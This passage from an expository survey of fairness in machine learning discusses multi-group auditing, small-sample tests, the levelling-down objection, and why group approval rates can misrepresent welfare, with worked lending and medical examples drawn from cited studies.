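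Ajarra and Basu calculate that directly estimating the largest gap takes a number of queries proportional to k/ε², where k is the number of groups and ε the permitted error. Their alternative shows the model one person from each group at a time and uses only the differences between its decisions. It skips comparisons whose results the auditor can already predict from earlier answers. After 1,000 queries, it generally had a much smaller error than direct estimation on three datasets, including German credit data with four groups. Skipping comparisons works only if the auditor knows what kind of model is being audited, because otherwise earlier answers would not make later ones predictable.

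An auditor can also choose a less demanding measure. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) argues that testing the largest gap over many groups takes too much data to be feasible. It borrows a measure from finance that averages over the worst cases instead of taking only the worst one. With suitable sampling, the amount of data needed does not depend on the number of groups, but the guarantee no longer covers every group individually.

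### Tests that adapt to group size

Fixed limits treat a gap of 0.10 in a group of 10 people the same as one in a group of 10,000. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) instead test whether chance could plausibly explain the difference between a group and everyone else. They use a standard large-sample test when each outcome has at least 30 people inside the group and at least 30 outside it, and a Bayesian method otherwise.

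Their calculations show how little the test can detect in a small group. If half of all applicants are refused, a group of 10 needs at least nine refusals to show a significant disadvantage. If 90% of all applicants are refused, the test can't provide evidence of discrimination against a group with fewer than 35 members, even if everyone in it is refused.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a fixed limit of 0.10 on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the limit in about half the splits, but their test never found a violation. For one large group in Adult, the gap stayed within the limit but was statistically significant. Significance shows only that a gap probably exists, so an auditor still has to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

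Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 12 groups all have equal true rates and an auditor runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) adjusts for multiple tests in an audit of simulated patients, covering 16 diseases and 15 attributes such as race, income and insurance. The size of an attribute's gap correlated only moderately with how often it was significant (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest one the data could reliably detect raised the correlation to 0.78. The paper also points out that an audit may find nothing because no disparity exists, because the auditor examined the wrong features or because the group was too small.

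*Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that running the same model with different numerical settings can change the verdict on whether a gap is within a limit of 0.05. In one comparison, the verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the uncertainty interval included the limit, and in none of the 43 where it did not. Some groups were very small, with only 43 and 31 positive cases in one comparison of true positive rates.

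### Leaving small groups out, or borrowing data for them

The simplest way to avoid unreliable estimates is to exclude small groups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for auditing models, lets the user set a minimum group size and attaches a confidence interval to every result. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools allow auditors to leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Excluding small groups makes the largest gap among the remaining groups more reliable, but a company could then refuse every applicant from an excluded group without affecting its score.

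Shrinkage keeps small groups in the audit. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses it to compare how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are across groups. The formula replaces a group's score with a weighted average of that score and the overall mean, giving the group's own score a weight of n/(n + λ), where n is the group's size. If λ is 50 and the overall mean is 0.50, a rate of 0.10 becomes 0.43 in a group of 10 and 0.14 in a group of 450. The small group's estimate is steadier, but if its true rate is 0.10, shrinkage hides most of the disadvantage.

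Popoola and Sheppard then combine the gaps in a way that falls between the sum and the maximum. They count only pairs that include one of the lowest-scoring groups, and they give a pair more weight the lower that group's score is. A gap between two groups that both do well therefore adds little or nothing to their measure, though it would add to the total gap.

Another approach estimates a subgroup's result using data from broader groups that share its characteristics. For older women, it would also use data about older people and about women. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that this gives considerably more accurate estimates than calculating each subgroup's result separately, especially for small subgroups. However, it can hide a disadvantage specific to the combination, as in the dataset of four people where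 age and sex each had a gap of zero. The method tests whether the broader groups explain the subgroups' results well enough, but this test also needs data and may miss a problem that affects only a few people.

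## When a smaller gap leaves groups worse off

Policy C ranks first on both the total gap and the largest gap, but every group would receive fewer loans under it than under policy A. With 100 applicants per group, group 1 would receive 10 fewer loans, groups 2 and 3 would each receive 30 fewer, and group 4 would receive 50 fewer.

Lowering the best-off group's rate also improves both measures as much as raising the worst-off group's rate does. If group 1's rate under policy A rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the total gap falls from 1.20 to 0.90 and the largest gap from 0.40 to 0.30. Both measures fall by the same amounts if group 4's rate drops from 0.70 to 0.60 instead, even though the first change adds ten loans and the second removes ten.

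### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off worse off without helping the worse-off. In the 1990s the British philosopher Derek Parfit turned it into an objection to egalitarianism:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it makes a situation better in at least one respect, however it happens.
2. One way to remove inequality is to bring everyone down to the level of the worst-off.
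3. That change harms some people and benefits nobody.
4. It is hard to believe that such a change is better in any respect, so it is hard to believe that inequality is bad in itself.

The argument applies to cutting every rate under policy A to 0.30, because groups 2, 3 and 4 lose a total of 80 loans and group 1 gains nothing. Policy C is more extreme because group 1 loses too.

Egalitarians who accept the first step can still deny that levelling down is better overall. Only strict egalitarians, who value nothing but equality, have to say that it is. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) illustrate strict egalitarianism with a lifeboat example from the philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen. The boat holds three people and will sink unless one goes overboard. For a strict egalitarian, it is better to keep all three aboard, because they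 then die as equals. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who also value welfare. But a lender who ranks policies by gaps alone is applying strict egalitarianism, even if the lender doesn't believe in it.

### A classifier as a planner's choice

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, connect the objection to the way engineers train classifiers. They start with a planner who hands out a limited resource so as to maximise a weighted sum of utilities:

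W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where the weights add up to 1

One can also work backwards from an allocation to the weights that would justify it. At the planner's optimum, moving a little of the resource from one person to another cannot raise W. Each person's weight multiplied by their marginal gain, mᵢ, must therefore be the same:

w₁m₁ = w₂m₂ = … = wₙmₙ

The weights are inversely proportional to the marginal gains. Suppose one more pound of credit would bring one borrower 2 units of utility and another borrower 1 unit. A lender who keeps the current allocation is acting as if the second borrower's utility mattered twice as much as the first's, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

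Hu and Chen prove that supporting weights exist for the decisions of any classifier that minimises a loss, with or without a fairness constraint. For yes-or-no decisions, they replace the marginal gain with the whole gain from approval. The equation is then of little use for learning about the lender, because weights that satisfy it make all sets of approvals of the same size equally good. A more informative condition is the inequality that each approved applicant's weighted gain must be at least as large as each refused applicant's. If a lender approves someone who would gain 1 and refuses someone who would gain 2, the approved applicant's weight must be at least double the refused applicant's.

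Knowing the weights lets critics compare them with those that economists have derived from tax policies, theories of justice and surveys. The translation does not always work in reverse, because a planner may prefer an allocation that no available classifier can produce. For classifiers that separate people with a flat boundary, Hu and Chen give an algorithm that lists every possible set of decisions. Its running time is proportional to nᵈ × d for n people and d features. For 1,000 people, it takes about two million steps with two features and 10³¹ with ten.

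### Tightening the constraint without helping anyone

Hu and Chen's main result concerns the support vector machine, a classifier that gives each person a score and approves those who score above zero. Training fits a boundary with a margin between approved and refused cases, and penalises examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

Approval rates are hard to constrain directly, because they jump whenever someone crosses the boundary. Hu and Chen therefore use a common substitute, which limits the covariance between group membership and score. For two groups, the constraint is

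p(1 − p) × |difference between the groups' average scores| ≤ ε

where p is one group's share of the population. Lowering ε makes the constraint stricter. Hu and Chen take a group's favourable-outcome rate as its welfare.

If ε falls only slightly, the scores change but every applicant gets the same decision as before. The stricter classifier is then no better for either group, and it is worse for the lender, whose training loss rises.

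A large enough reduction changes the decision for at least one applicant. Hu and Chen identify conditions under which that person loses an approval and no other decision changes, which leaves the person's group and the lender worse off and nobody better off. If a further reduction takes an approval from a member of the other group, both groups can end up worse off.

A smaller gap can leave groups worse off because the constraint applies to average scores, while welfare depends on how many scores are above zero. The table uses invented scores for two groups of three applicants.

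| Constraint | Group 1 scores | Group 2 scores | Difference in averages | Approvals in groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 3, 1, −1 | 1, −2, −2 | 2.0 | 2 and 1 |
| Stricter | 2, −0.5, −0.9 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 and 0 |

The stricter constraint reduces the covariance from 0.50 to 0.10, but each group loses an approval. The gap between their approval rates, the outcome people care about, stays at one-third.

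Hu and Chen also trained the classifier on the Adult income data, with men and women as the groups. The constraint affected the result only when ε was below about 0.175. As ε fell further, the groups' welfare sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and some looser classifiers Pareto-dominated stricter ones. They conclude that always preferring a smaller ε violates the Pareto principle.

That conclusion requires only some cases of harm, so it doesn't show how common they are. The calculation of when decisions change counts applicants as misclassified once their scores fall inside the margin, although such scores can still be on the correct side of the boundary, as stated in the paper's appendix. This may make the Adult curves inexact, but the basic problem remains because nothing in the constraint rewards approvals.

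### Strict egalitarianism by default

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the whole field has drifted into this position. Researchers measure fairness as a difference between groups because differences are easy to calculate, and their methods then correct only that difference. The paper calls the result "strict egalitarianism by default", a philosophy that few of these researchers chose or would defend.

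Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and has lower recall (true positive rate) for Black patients. As an illustration, suppose 100 people in each group will develop cancer, and the system identifies 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white ones. Its designers can relabel some Black patients from low risk to high risk, choosing those whose predictions are least certain. This causes more false alarms, but a needless scan does far less harm than a missed cancer.

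Suppose the designers stop at 70 because further relabelling would cause too many false alarms. They can still close the gap by relabelling white patients from high risk to low risk until the system identifies only 70 of them too. This makes recall equal, but ten more cancers go undetected and no Black patient benefits.

Optimisation tends towards this result because groups can be equal at any level. Engineers usually select the most accurate of the classifiers with equal recall or equal approval rates, and changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Suppose a lender has to close a gap of 20 approvals between two groups of 100. Among the refusals in the disadvantaged group, the least certain is 51% likely to be right, the next 52%, and so on, and the same is true of the approvals in the other group. Reversing a decision that is 51% likely to be right loses 0.02 correct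 decisions on average, and each further reversal in the same group loses 0.02 more than the one before. Approving 20 more people in the disadvantaged group therefore loses 4.2 correct decisions, while approving ten more there and refusing ten more in the other group loses 2.2.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by running example code from two popular toolkits. With Microsoft's Fairlearn, they equalised approval rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn on the Adult data. Each time, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. The same happened in an example from IBM's AI Fairness 360.

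These experiments alone do not establish levelling down in Parfit's sense, since one group gained. The question is whether that gain required the other group's loss. Readers cannot tell from standard reports, which give only the difference between the groups and not each group's rate.

### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose the *minimum rate constraint*, which sets a floor for every group's approval rate, recall or precision but does not limit the gap between groups. Lowering one group's rate never helps satisfy it. With a floor of 0.50, a lender using policy A would have to raise group 1's rate from 0.30 to 0.50 and could leave the other groups' rates unchanged. The lender would make 220 loans, and the largest gap would also fall to 0.20.

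The method gives each group its own cut-off, tries many combinations, and discards any classifier that another one beats on both accuracy and the lowest group rate. One worked example on the Adult data compares setting a floor for the lowest group rate with enforcing ordinary statistical parity. Enforcing parity lowered men's rate of favourable predictions and raised women's. Raising the floor increased women's rate until it reached men's, and then both rose together.

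Reaching parity in this way reduced accuracy more than the ordinary method did. A lower floor raised women's rate to the level they would have had under ordinary parity, left men's rate unchanged, and reduced accuracy less than ordinary parity did. The comparison used training data, so the results could be less clear-cut for new people.

A high floor has its own drawbacks. More than 75% of the people in the Adult data have the unfavourable label, so a classifier that gave everyone the favourable one would be right less than 25% of the time. Someone also has to choose the floor, and inequality above it no longer counts. If the lender has only 200 loans to give, equal rates are the only way to meet a floor of 0.50.

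### Evidence from computer vision

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found harm to the worse-served group as well. They trained networks to recognise features such as glasses or a smile in celebrity photographs, and compared results for people labelled male with those for everyone else. The table gives averages over 13 features, in per cent. FairMixup has its own baseline because it used a smaller network and larger images.

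| Model | True positive rate, better group | True positive rate, worse group | Gap | Accuracy, worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 | 90.1 |
| With a penalty for the gap | 56.1 | 52.3 | 3.8 | 87.9 |
| With extra synthetic images | 74.1 | 59.8 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| FairMixup baseline | 80.9 | 72.9 | 8.0 | 91.4 |
| FairMixup | 47.9 | 44.3 | 3.6 | 86.4 |

The penalty removed more than two-thirds of the gap, but the worse-served group's true positive rate fell by 9 points. All seven existing methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested lowered that group's accuracy. Their own method, which generates extra training images for whichever group the network currently serves worst, raised it slightly. That method also widened the gap in true positive rates, so a designer choosing models by that gap would have rejected it.

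Zietlow and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the networks. A large network can classify almost every training image correctly, so both groups' error rates, and the gap between them, are close to zero during training, and a constraint on training errors has almost nothing to correct. The gap on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group, and making the network worse for everyone is an easy way to shrink it. They recommend judging a model by its worst group's error and collecting more data on that group.

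### How common is it?

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of tabular data such as credit and income records, disputes that this pattern is general. It tested eight methods on 32 tasks with two groups each. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. Reweighting the training data, for example, raised the disadvantaged group's average rate from 0.348 to 0.385 and lowered the advantaged group's from 0.489 to 0.446.

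Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with levelling down. They suggest that methods for tabular data generalise better, noting that the average training error was 9%, whereas in computer vision it is close to zero. But they describe the same pattern that Mittelstadt and colleagues found in the two toolkits, so part of the disagreement is about what to call it.

Another of their experiments suggests that the advantaged group's loss was often avoidable. They applied the leading method, MirrorFair, only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to both groups, this left the disadvantaged group's selection rate statistically unchanged in 31 of 32 tasks. The advantaged group's rate was higher in 19 tasks and lower in one. This version also produced about ten more favourable decisions per 1,000 people. If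 a lender can make those extra approvals, applying MirrorFair to both groups reduces the advantaged group's approvals when this isn't necessary to help the disadvantaged group, which is levelling down by Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition.

By the gap in selection rates, the gentler version was nevertheless worse in 16 tasks and better in only one. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 tasks with four groups each, measuring the largest gap. The gentler version left the two least advantaged groups' selection rates unchanged and raised the most advantaged group's in eight tasks. The largest gap was wider in six tasks and narrower in one.

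Whether a smaller gap leaves groups worse off also depends on what counts as a benefit. Chen and colleagues looked mainly at selection and true positive rates, while *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) looked at accuracy on tabular data from the US Census Bureau. Setting separate cut-offs for each group to achieve equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. When both outcomes were given equal weight, accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-served combination. Other methods did much less harm.

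Levelling down can also happen in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to show ads more evenly across groups. The evaluation found that the system improved the settlement's compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as jobs.

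### Can equality matter if it benefits nobody?

Temkin accepts that levelling down helps nobody, but argues that it could still be an improvement in one respect. The objection to levelling down relies on what he calls "the Slogan", the principle that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He argues that this principle is false. He thinks it would be bad in one respect if the cruellest people who ever lived fared better than the kindest, even if this were worse for nobody. Fairness could likewise make a situation better in one respect without benefiting anyone.

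On this view, a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are. Temkin does not conclude that anyone should blind the sighted, because other things matter more. He therefore defends the claim that a gap is bad, but not the practice of ranking policies by gaps alone. His argument does not show that we should choose C over D, because C's equality must be weighed against its 190 fewer loans.

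The reply is also of limited use against Hu and Chen's result. A pluralist who shares Temkin's view could accept losses for both groups in return for a real gain in equality, but the covariance can fall while approval rates remain just as unequal.

### What unequal treatment expresses

Another defence of levelling down appeals to respect. If a state gives a benefit to one group and denies it to another, the excluded group suffers an insult as well as a material loss, and withdrawing the benefit from everyone might at least remove the insult. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), an American case about spousal benefits that favoured women. The court identified the injury as the stigma of unequal treatment, so taking the benefit away from women could count as a remedy.

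Levelling down can also express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Benton County, Oregon, temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Both decisions reduced the gap in access to zero, so a gap measure gives them the same score.

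The defence works best where the unequal treatment is public and deliberate. It does little to justify missing diagnoses in the cancer patients, a serious harm to accept for removing a difference in recall. It is weaker still when a support vector machine rejects an extra applicant because its boundary has shifted slightly. Mittelstadt and colleagues do allow that developers might temporarily lower a model's performance for its best-served customers, to pressure a company into improving it for the others. Each use of this tactic would need its own justification.

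### Does accuracy prevent the problem?

Engineers seldom minimise only the gap. They look for an accurate model whose gap is small enough, and an accurate model will rarely treat everyone as badly as possible. This is a good reply to the objection that fairness metrics would lead lenders directly to policy C.

Taking accuracy into account does not answer Hu and Chen, whose classifier already minimises a loss subject to a fairness constraint. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, the advantaged group's rate is lowered in order to preserve accuracy. Accuracy can also favour refusing people. On the Adult data, a model that gave everyone the unfavourable label would have no gaps between groups and would be right more than 75% of the time.

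A strict limit on lost accuracy does seem to help. Tomar found that when equalized-odds cut-offs narrowed a gap between races or sexes, results for combinations of race and sex got worse in 94.2% of cases. Only 1.7% of the cases stayed within one percentage point of the original model's accuracy, and results got worse in 61.7% of those. Rerunning the original model with a different random seed gave a rate of 55.0%, and the difference is within the margin of error. The limit removed most of the harmful models by rejecting nearly all the models this method produced.

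A limit on lost benefits addresses the objection more directly. The evaluation of Meta's system cites simulations in which fairness measures for ads risked levelling down unless the designer required that the total number of ads shown not fall. For groups of equal size, a similar rule for loans would mean that no group could lose unless another gained. It would rule out a move from A to C, but it would still allow a move from B to E, which narrows the largest gap while lowering the worst-off group's rate from 0.32 to 0.30. A lender would need to set a minimum rate for each group to prevent that.

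## Whether a group's rate measures its welfare

A minimum approval rate protects a group only if approvals are good for its members. The welfare scores of the four lending policies depend on the same assumption, since they use a group's approval rate as its welfare. If the assumption is wrong, the rates are the wrong inputs for the sum, the maximum and every function between them.

### Loans that harm the borrower

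A borrower who defaults can end up worse off than an applicant the bank refused. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this with credit scores. In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

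which is positive when p is above 2/3. The bank has a cut-off of its own. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it profits only from applicants with p above 0.80. Borrowers between the two cut-offs would gain on average from loans that lose the bank money, so pressure to lend more helps a group at first and harms it later.

In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 20 would repay with probability 0.90, 20 with probability 0.70 and 60 with probability 0.40. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

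| Approval rate | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 (most profitable) | +10.5 |
| 0.40 | +12 |
| 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −12 |

If another group has a rate of 0.80, giving this group the same rate closes the gap but lowers its average score by 12 points. Giving it a rate of 0.40 leaves a gap of 0.40 but raises its average score by 12 points. The harmful policy therefore looks fairer whether we measure the total gap or the largest gap.

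Under an equal-rate rule, the bank picks the common rate by weighing its profits from both groups. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the closer that rate is to the one the bank would choose for the other group alone. Small minorities therefore run the greatest risk of receiving too many loans.

Liu and colleagues ran the simulation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the black group's average score, while equal true positive rates raised it about as much as unconstrained profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that neither criterion lowered the average. Liu and colleagues also found settings where equal true positive rates cause harm and equal approval rates do not, so neither criterion is always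 safer. Both criteria do better when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness, because without them it would lend that group too little.

The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and in the model a refusal doesn't change the applicant's score. A credit score is also only one part of welfare, and a loan that paid for urgent surgery could leave the borrower better off even if they defaulted. The simulation shows that a higher rate can mean lower welfare, but not how often this happens.

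### Four choices behind a metric

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, replace the rate with an explicit utility for the person the decision affects. Let d be 1 if the lender approves an applicant and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The applicant's utility is

u = w₁₁dy + w₁₀d(1 − y) + w₀₁(1 − d)y + w₀₀(1 − d)(1 − y)

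Only one of the four terms applies to any one person. For example, w₁₀ is the value of a loan to someone who defaults. Choosing these values is the first of four decisions in the framework. The second is which groups to compare, and Baumann and colleagues require group membership to be a plausible cause of the inequality. The third is which features, such as need or merit, give people different claims to the benefit. The last is the pattern of justice, meaning the rule for what counts as a just distribution. For two groups with average utilities E₁ and E₂ among people with equal claims, the main patterns are:

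- egalitarian: E₁ = E₂;
- maximin: no available decision rule gives the worse-off group a higher average;
- prioritarian: the rule maximises k times the worse-off group's average plus the better-off group's average, with k above 1;
- sufficientarian: E₁ and E₂ both reach a minimum level t.

Statistical parity is the egalitarian pattern when everyone has the same claim, w₁₁ and w₁₀ are 1, and the other two utilities are 0. More generally, if approval adds the same positive amount v to everyone's utility, each utility gap is v times the gap in approval rates. The total gap, the largest gap, the utilitarian function and maximin then each rank policies the same way whether computed from utilities or rates. Comparing true positive rates instead assumes that only people who would repay have a claim, so it treats what happens to defaulters as irrelevant to fairness.

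Which group is worst off can depend on the utility values assigned to the outcomes. Suppose each group has 100 applicants and, under policy A, the groups with higher approval rates mostly also have more defaults. A repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower and a refusal 0. The last three columns show each group's average utility for three possible values of a default.

| Group | Rate | Repaid | Defaults | Default worth 0 | Default worth −1 | Default worth −2 |
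|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 27 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 45 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 42 | 28 | 0.42 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

Group 1 is worst off if a default does little harm to the borrower. If that harm is more than 0.6 times the benefit of a repaid loan, group 4 is worst off, although it has the highest approval rate. A maximin lender would then help group 4 by refusing its riskiest applicants, whereas a lender comparing approval rates would still concentrate on group 1.

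In Baumann and colleagues' medical example, a drug cures a cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. A year with untreated cancer counts as −0.4 years of healthy life, a year with the side effects as −0.8 and a successful treatment as 0. The drug therefore benefits patients on average if their chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and the hospital treats exactly those patients. If a smaller share of minority patients qualifies, equal treatment rates require treating some who don't. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects can expect −0.56 with the drug and −0.4 without it. If the side effects counted as only −0.2, the drug would benefit everyone, and the extra treatments would help the minority.

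Equal rates can leave welfare unequal even when every approval is beneficial. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, point out that a job interview is worth more to someone who is unemployed. If one group has more unemployed members, the same rate gives it a larger benefit.

### Inequality within groups

Even an accurate average utility can hide large differences between a group's members. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measure inequality between individuals with an index from economics. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and mean benefit μ, the version in their experiments is

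I = (1/2n) × Σ[(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]

The index splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. The Gini coefficient, which is closely related to the total gap, does not generally split this way.

Speicher and colleagues assign a benefit of 1 to a correct decision, 2 to an undeserved approval and 0 to a wrongful refusal. The table compares two invented classifiers on two groups of four people.

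| Classifier | Group 1 benefits | Group 2 benefits | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second classifier equalises the group averages by making two more mistakes. It approves an undeserving applicant in group 1 and refuses a deserving one in group 2, which doubles total inequality.

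Speicher and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when no model at a given level of accuracy minimises both total inequality and its between-group part. Any model that minimises the between-group part then has more inequality within groups, and more in total, than the model with the least total inequality.

They also observed the conflict on the COMPAS data when they trained classifiers to reduce the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously, and total inequality also rose over part of the range.

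For logistic regression on the same data, the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01, while total inequality reached almost 0.6. This contrast makes group gaps look less important than they are. Yes-or-no decisions create large differences between individuals even when every group has the same mix of outcomes, and averaging over a large group removes most of that variation. The between-group share also grows as the groups get narrower, and it reaches 100% when each person is a separate group. The benefit scale is also open to dispute because it gives the highest value to an undeserved approval, which makes sense for a defendant who wants to be released but not for a borrower whom a default would harm.

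### Individual welfare in training

Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, put individual welfare into the training process. Their method minimises prediction error while keeping a welfare score above a floor τ:

(b₁^q + b₂^q + … + bₙ^q)/n ≥ τ, with q between 0 and 1

This is the alpha fairness family with q = 1 − α, applied to individuals. A lower q gives more weight to people with small benefits. One of the paper's examples compares a model that gives five people benefits of 0.80 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. The first model does better on an inequality measure, although four of the five people do better under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02. With q = 0.5, the second model has the higher welfare score, about 1.00 compared with 0.89.

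Heidari and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS and on data about crime in American communities. Raising the floor reduced both individual inequality and accuracy. It also narrowed the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates, although the training objective did not refer to groups. Differences between groups in average predictions changed less consistently. On the crime data they shrank at first and then grew back, because the model met a high floor mainly by adding the same amount to everyone's prediction, which leaves gaps unchanged.

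The method also has an extreme solution. In the COMPAS experiment, no favourable prediction counted as a harm, so maximising welfare alone would have given everyone a favourable prediction. Only the need for accuracy prevented this. A lender who used the same benefits would need an accurate estimate of the harm caused by default to avoid the overlending in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

### Wrongs without a loss of welfare

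A welfare function of this kind is anonymous: its score depends on how many people receive each benefit, not on who they are. Suppose a lender has 200 loans for 400 applicants, and each loan is worth the same to whoever receives it. If the function counts loans received instead of chances of a loan, policies A and B have the same score. A policy that refuses everyone in groups 1 and 2 because of their ethnicity and approves everyone else also has that score, even though most people would regard it as seriously wrong.

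Discrimination can even leave its victim better off. If a bank refuses an applicant because of her ethnicity, and she would have defaulted, the refusal may protect her finances, but she still has a complaint about how the bank treated her. Philosophers disagree about the basis of that complaint. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, whether or not it harms them. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. Someone who holds his view has to explain the applicant's complaint without appealing to harm to her, for instance by citing the harm that such practices do in general.

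If the wrong lies in how people are treated, a gap in rates is evidence of that wrong but doesn't measure its severity. Weerts and colleagues connect this idea to formal equality of opportunity, which requires decision-makers to judge applicants only on relevant characteristics. Rates may therefore differ if those characteristics differ between groups. An employer who relies on performance reviews that underrate women violates this principle, because equally good candidates receive different decisions. A gap in rates helps to reveal the violation, but telling it apart from a legitimate difference requires a view about the candidates' real abilities.

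Equal rates can also conceal discrimination. A lender could refuse qualified women because of their sex and approve the same number of unqualified women, leaving women's overall approval rate unchanged. The four-fifths rule fits the evidential view well because an employer can still justify a low ratio.

### When the evidence becomes a target

Weerts and colleagues apply Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...", to fairness metrics. In their example, a disease is equally common in two groups but causes fewer visible symptoms in one. Doctors miss more cases in that group, so its lower treatment rate is good evidence of a problem. Equalizing the rates means treating more of its members without knowing which are ill. This closes the gap, but the extra treatments may go to healthy people, who suffer the side effects.

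The algorithm they examine, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gives each group its own cut-off. For accurate probabilities, and if correct decisions cost nothing, the cut-off that minimises expected costs is

t = cost of a wrongful approval/(cost of a wrongful approval + cost of a wrongful refusal)

A bank that loses 4 on a default and misses a profit of 1 on a wrongful refusal should set its cut-off at a 0.80 probability of repayment. If the algorithm lowers one group's cut-off to 0.60, the bank is acting as if a default in that group cost only 1.5 times as much as a wrongful refusal. There may be a good reason for this, such as past injustice towards the group, but the algorithm set the lower cut-off to equalise a statistic.

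Separate cut-offs are sometimes not enough to equalise both kinds of error, and the algorithm then makes some decisions at random. Two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions, which conflicts with the principle of treating like cases alike. Randomising cannot improve predictions for the group whose predictions are less accurate, so it may equalise the error rates only by making predictions worse for the other group.

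### Inequality and power outside the system

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe argue that the leading definitions of fairness permit any inequality based on "merit", cover only treatment within one algorithm, and leave out differences within groups. They propose asking how an algorithm changes inequality across society and who has the power to choose its objective.

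The two kinds of evaluation can conflict. Suppose a lender learns to predict repayment perfectly and approves exactly the people who would repay. Every group has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so equalized odds holds. But if most of those people were already well off, the new system could widen the wealth gap, because the lender would now reject some poorer applicants it used to approve when it was less certain. A policy that favoured poorer applicants would reduce inequality but violate equalized odds. Baumann and colleagues cite Kasy and Abebe for the related point that parity rules out unequal treatment even where social justice might call for it.

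Replacing rates with utilities answers only part of this criticism. A welfare function can include applicants' wealth and what happens to them later, but the lender still decides whose welfare counts and how much profit to give up for it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, studies how people outside a company can gain influence when users of a music platform coordinate their behaviour to steer its recommendations towards emerging artists, without access to the underlying model. A metric that the platform calculates about its own decisions does not show whether users have such influence.

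### Rates that can be observed

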